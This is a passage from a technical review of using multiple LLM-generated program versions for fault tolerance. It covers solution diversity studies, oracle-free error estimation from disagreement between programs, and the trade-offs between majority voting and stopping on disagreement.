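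In *DivAlgo*, a much larger comparison, Jangra and Muresan (2026) found a wider gap. They asked 24 models for 50 solutions to each of 1,000 contest problems and scored the variety of the algorithms, where 1 means all the solutions were alike. Human solutions scored 14.27, while those from the most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84. The choice of problems favored people somewhat, because each problem had to have at least two clearly different human solutions.

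Special prompting and sampling methods, such as repeatedly asking for a solution unlike the previous ones, raised one model to 70.5% of the human score. Jangra and Muresan got a lower score by pooling ordinary solutions from all 24 models. Those solutions tended to follow the approach most popular among people.

Nogueira and colleagues found nearly the opposite for failures. Changing the model reduced their overlap, but changing the prompt hardly did. This may be partly because their prompts asked for an unconventional solution without showing the model its earlier ones. The two studies also measure different things, since programs with different algorithms can share a misunderstanding and programs with the same algorithm can contain different slips.

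Programs can vary more in behavior even when their code varies less. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models 108 tasks that specified only the form of the input and let them choose what to calculate. Models trained to match people's preferences wrote less varied code than the base models they came from. But they produced more programs that ran without errors and behaved differently from one another, mainly because far more of their programs ran. These tasks have no correct answer, so the results can't show whether the programs would fail together on a task that has one.

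*Multi-Programming Language Ensemble for Code Generation in Large Language Model* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses several programming languages to repair programs rather than to vote on them. The system asks a model for a Python program and runs a few visible tests. If the program fails, the system asks for a Java version, translates it back into Python and tests again. If that fails too, it does the same with C++. Across seven models, this raised the share of programs that passed the hidden tests on HumanEval by 1 to 8 percentage points. The paper's headline gain of 17.92 points also required a search through many candidate programs.

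The gains may come from the system's extra attempts rather than from the different languages. Xue and colleagues did not compare the system with three attempts in Python. The largest gain, 8.3 points for GPT-3.5, shrank to 0.8 on a version of the benchmark with many more tests per task, so most of the additional programs that passed the original tests may still have contained faults.

Zheng, Okamura and Dohi (2025), in *Can Generative AI Enhance the Effectiveness of N-Version Programming?*, ask the general question behind all this work. The most direct way to choose programs for a voting system would be by their failures instead of their code, but this would help only if a model's failures on earlier problems predicted where it would fail on a new one. If an engineer already had tests with known answers for the new problem, they could generate hundreds of programs and keep the three whose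 failures overlap least, but, as with Almeida and colleagues' pools, they could instead keep one program that passes all the tests.

### Disagreement without an oracle

If a specification allows only one correct output, two programs that give different outputs cannot both be right. A developer without an oracle can therefore generate several programs, run them on the same inputs and look for disagreements. Kessel and Atkinson (2025), in *N-version assessment and enhancement of generative AI*, propose generating several versions of the tests as well as the code. To choose a program automatically, the developer can take one from the largest group with identical outputs, as in *LLMs as a Jury*, though the programs in that group may share a mistake.

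Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, show how to estimate error from disagreement. They call the probability that two programs from the same model give different outputs on a random input the model's incoherence, *I*. The error, *E*, is the probability that one program's output is wrong. When two outputs differ, at least one is wrong, and the chance that at least one of two programs is wrong cannot exceed 2*E*. Therefore

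*I* ≤ 2*E*

If two programs written by the same model disagree on 6% of inputs, that model's programs are wrong on at least 3% of inputs on average. The disagreement rate doesn't give an upper limit on the error rate, because programs can agree on the same wrong answer.

Valentin and colleagues tested the method on two benchmarks of short Python tasks, with ten programs and 1,000 generated inputs per task. The table gives averages for 16 models.

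| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 30% | 11% |
| Incoherence | 12% | 6% |
| Tasks with errors on which the programs disagreed | 69% | 66% |
| Error on tasks with no disagreement | 19% | 5% |

Disagreement revealed about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors. Agreement was weak evidence of correctness on MBPP, where programs that never disagreed were still wrong on 19% of inputs.

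Adding programs helped more than adding inputs. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task revealed 40% of the tasks with errors, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%. Fifty programs cost about 10 cents per task. With ten programs, increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised the rate only from 68% to 74%, as expected if most of the missed errors were common to all ten.

We can also use the published averages to estimate how often two programs give the same wrong output. The probability is at least *E* − *I*, which holds if the programs disagree only when both are wrong, and at most *E* − *I*/2, which holds if they disagree only when one is right. The researchers' sampling compares a program with itself one time in ten, so the incoherence of two separate programs is higher than the published average, at about 13.4% on MBPP. When one program is wrong, a second program from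 the same model therefore gives the same wrong output 56% to 78% of the time on MBPP and 41% to 70% of the time on HumanEval. Some of these matches could come from faulty or ambiguous tasks, which Valentin and colleagues acknowledge may be present.

Valentin and colleagues say that their method never raises a false alarm, but this holds only if there is a single correct output. In the Launch Interceptor problem, two programs could disagree because the specification allowed them to use different angles. Such an alarm is still useful because it reveals an ambiguity that the developer can fix.

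### When two wrong answers match

The result of a vote among three versions depends on whether the wrong outputs match. In the earlier example of the nine-hour shift, a new program C gives seven hours because its author knew about the clock change but adjusted the time in the wrong direction. Program D correctly gives nine.

| Versions | Outputs in hours | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| D, another correct program, A | 9, 9, 8 | 9, correct |
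| D, A, C | 9, 8, 7 | No majority |
| D, A, B | 9, 8, 8 | 8, wrong |

In both the second and third rows, two of the three programs are wrong. In the second row, the two wrong outputs differ, so the voter can report an error even though it cannot identify the correct program. In the third, the wrong outputs match and outvote the correct one.

Now suppose each version reports only whether the shift lasted more than eight hours. D outputs yes, and A and C output no. The vote is now wrong in the second row too, because A and C make different mistakes that lead to the same output. With only two possible outputs, a majority always exists, so the voter never raises an alarm. An engineer can preserve some of the disagreement by comparing the calculated hours before each version reduces them to yes or no, though this gives the versions' authors less freedom to differ.

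### Voting or stopping

A system can stop whenever any version disagrees, as Galápagos does, instead of accepting the majority's answer. It then gives a wrong answer only if all the versions give the same wrong answer. The next table compares the two rules for three versions that give yes-or-no outputs and each fail on 1,000 inputs in a million.

| Share of versions that fail | Wrong answers, majority vote | Wrong answers, stopping | Stops |
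|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% on every input | 3 | 0.001 | 2,997 |
| 10% on 1% of inputs | 280 | 10 | 2,700 |
| 80% on 0.125% of inputs | 1,120 | 640 | 600 |

Stopping reduces wrong answers in every row, but in the first two rows it does so by giving no answer almost three times as often as a single version would fail. Stopping helps least in the last row, where all three versions are often wrong together. If the outputs were numbers and no two wrong answers ever matched, the majority vote in the second row would give no wrong answers and report an error on 280 inputs.

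The failures of the coding agents' Launch Interceptor programs show a similar trade-off. An average group of three programs that decides by majority vote gives a wrong answer on 131 inputs in a million. If the group instead stopped at every disagreement, it would give a wrong answer on at most about 20 in a million, but it would stop on about 990. A group that contained the worst program would stop on at least 10,000.

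Like the two-version Airbus and railway designs, a system that stops when its versions disagree needs a safe state to switch to. Ron and colleagues suggest that Galápagos could use a vote when a program has to keep running. Stopping also lets attackers halt the service with an input that causes an error in just one version.

Stopping when programs disagree is much less of a problem during development, when someone can investigate each disagreement, correct the code and then release a single program. One correct version is enough to expose a mistake that the majority shares. Eighteen of the 48 agents' programs contained the circle mistake, so a random selection of ten would include programs with and without it 99.5% of the time. Given such a mix, running the ten programs on 10,000 random inputs would have about a 98% chance of producing a disagreement over the circle, without any oracle. A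 majority vote would discard the minority's answer, but a developer could investigate and find out which side was right.
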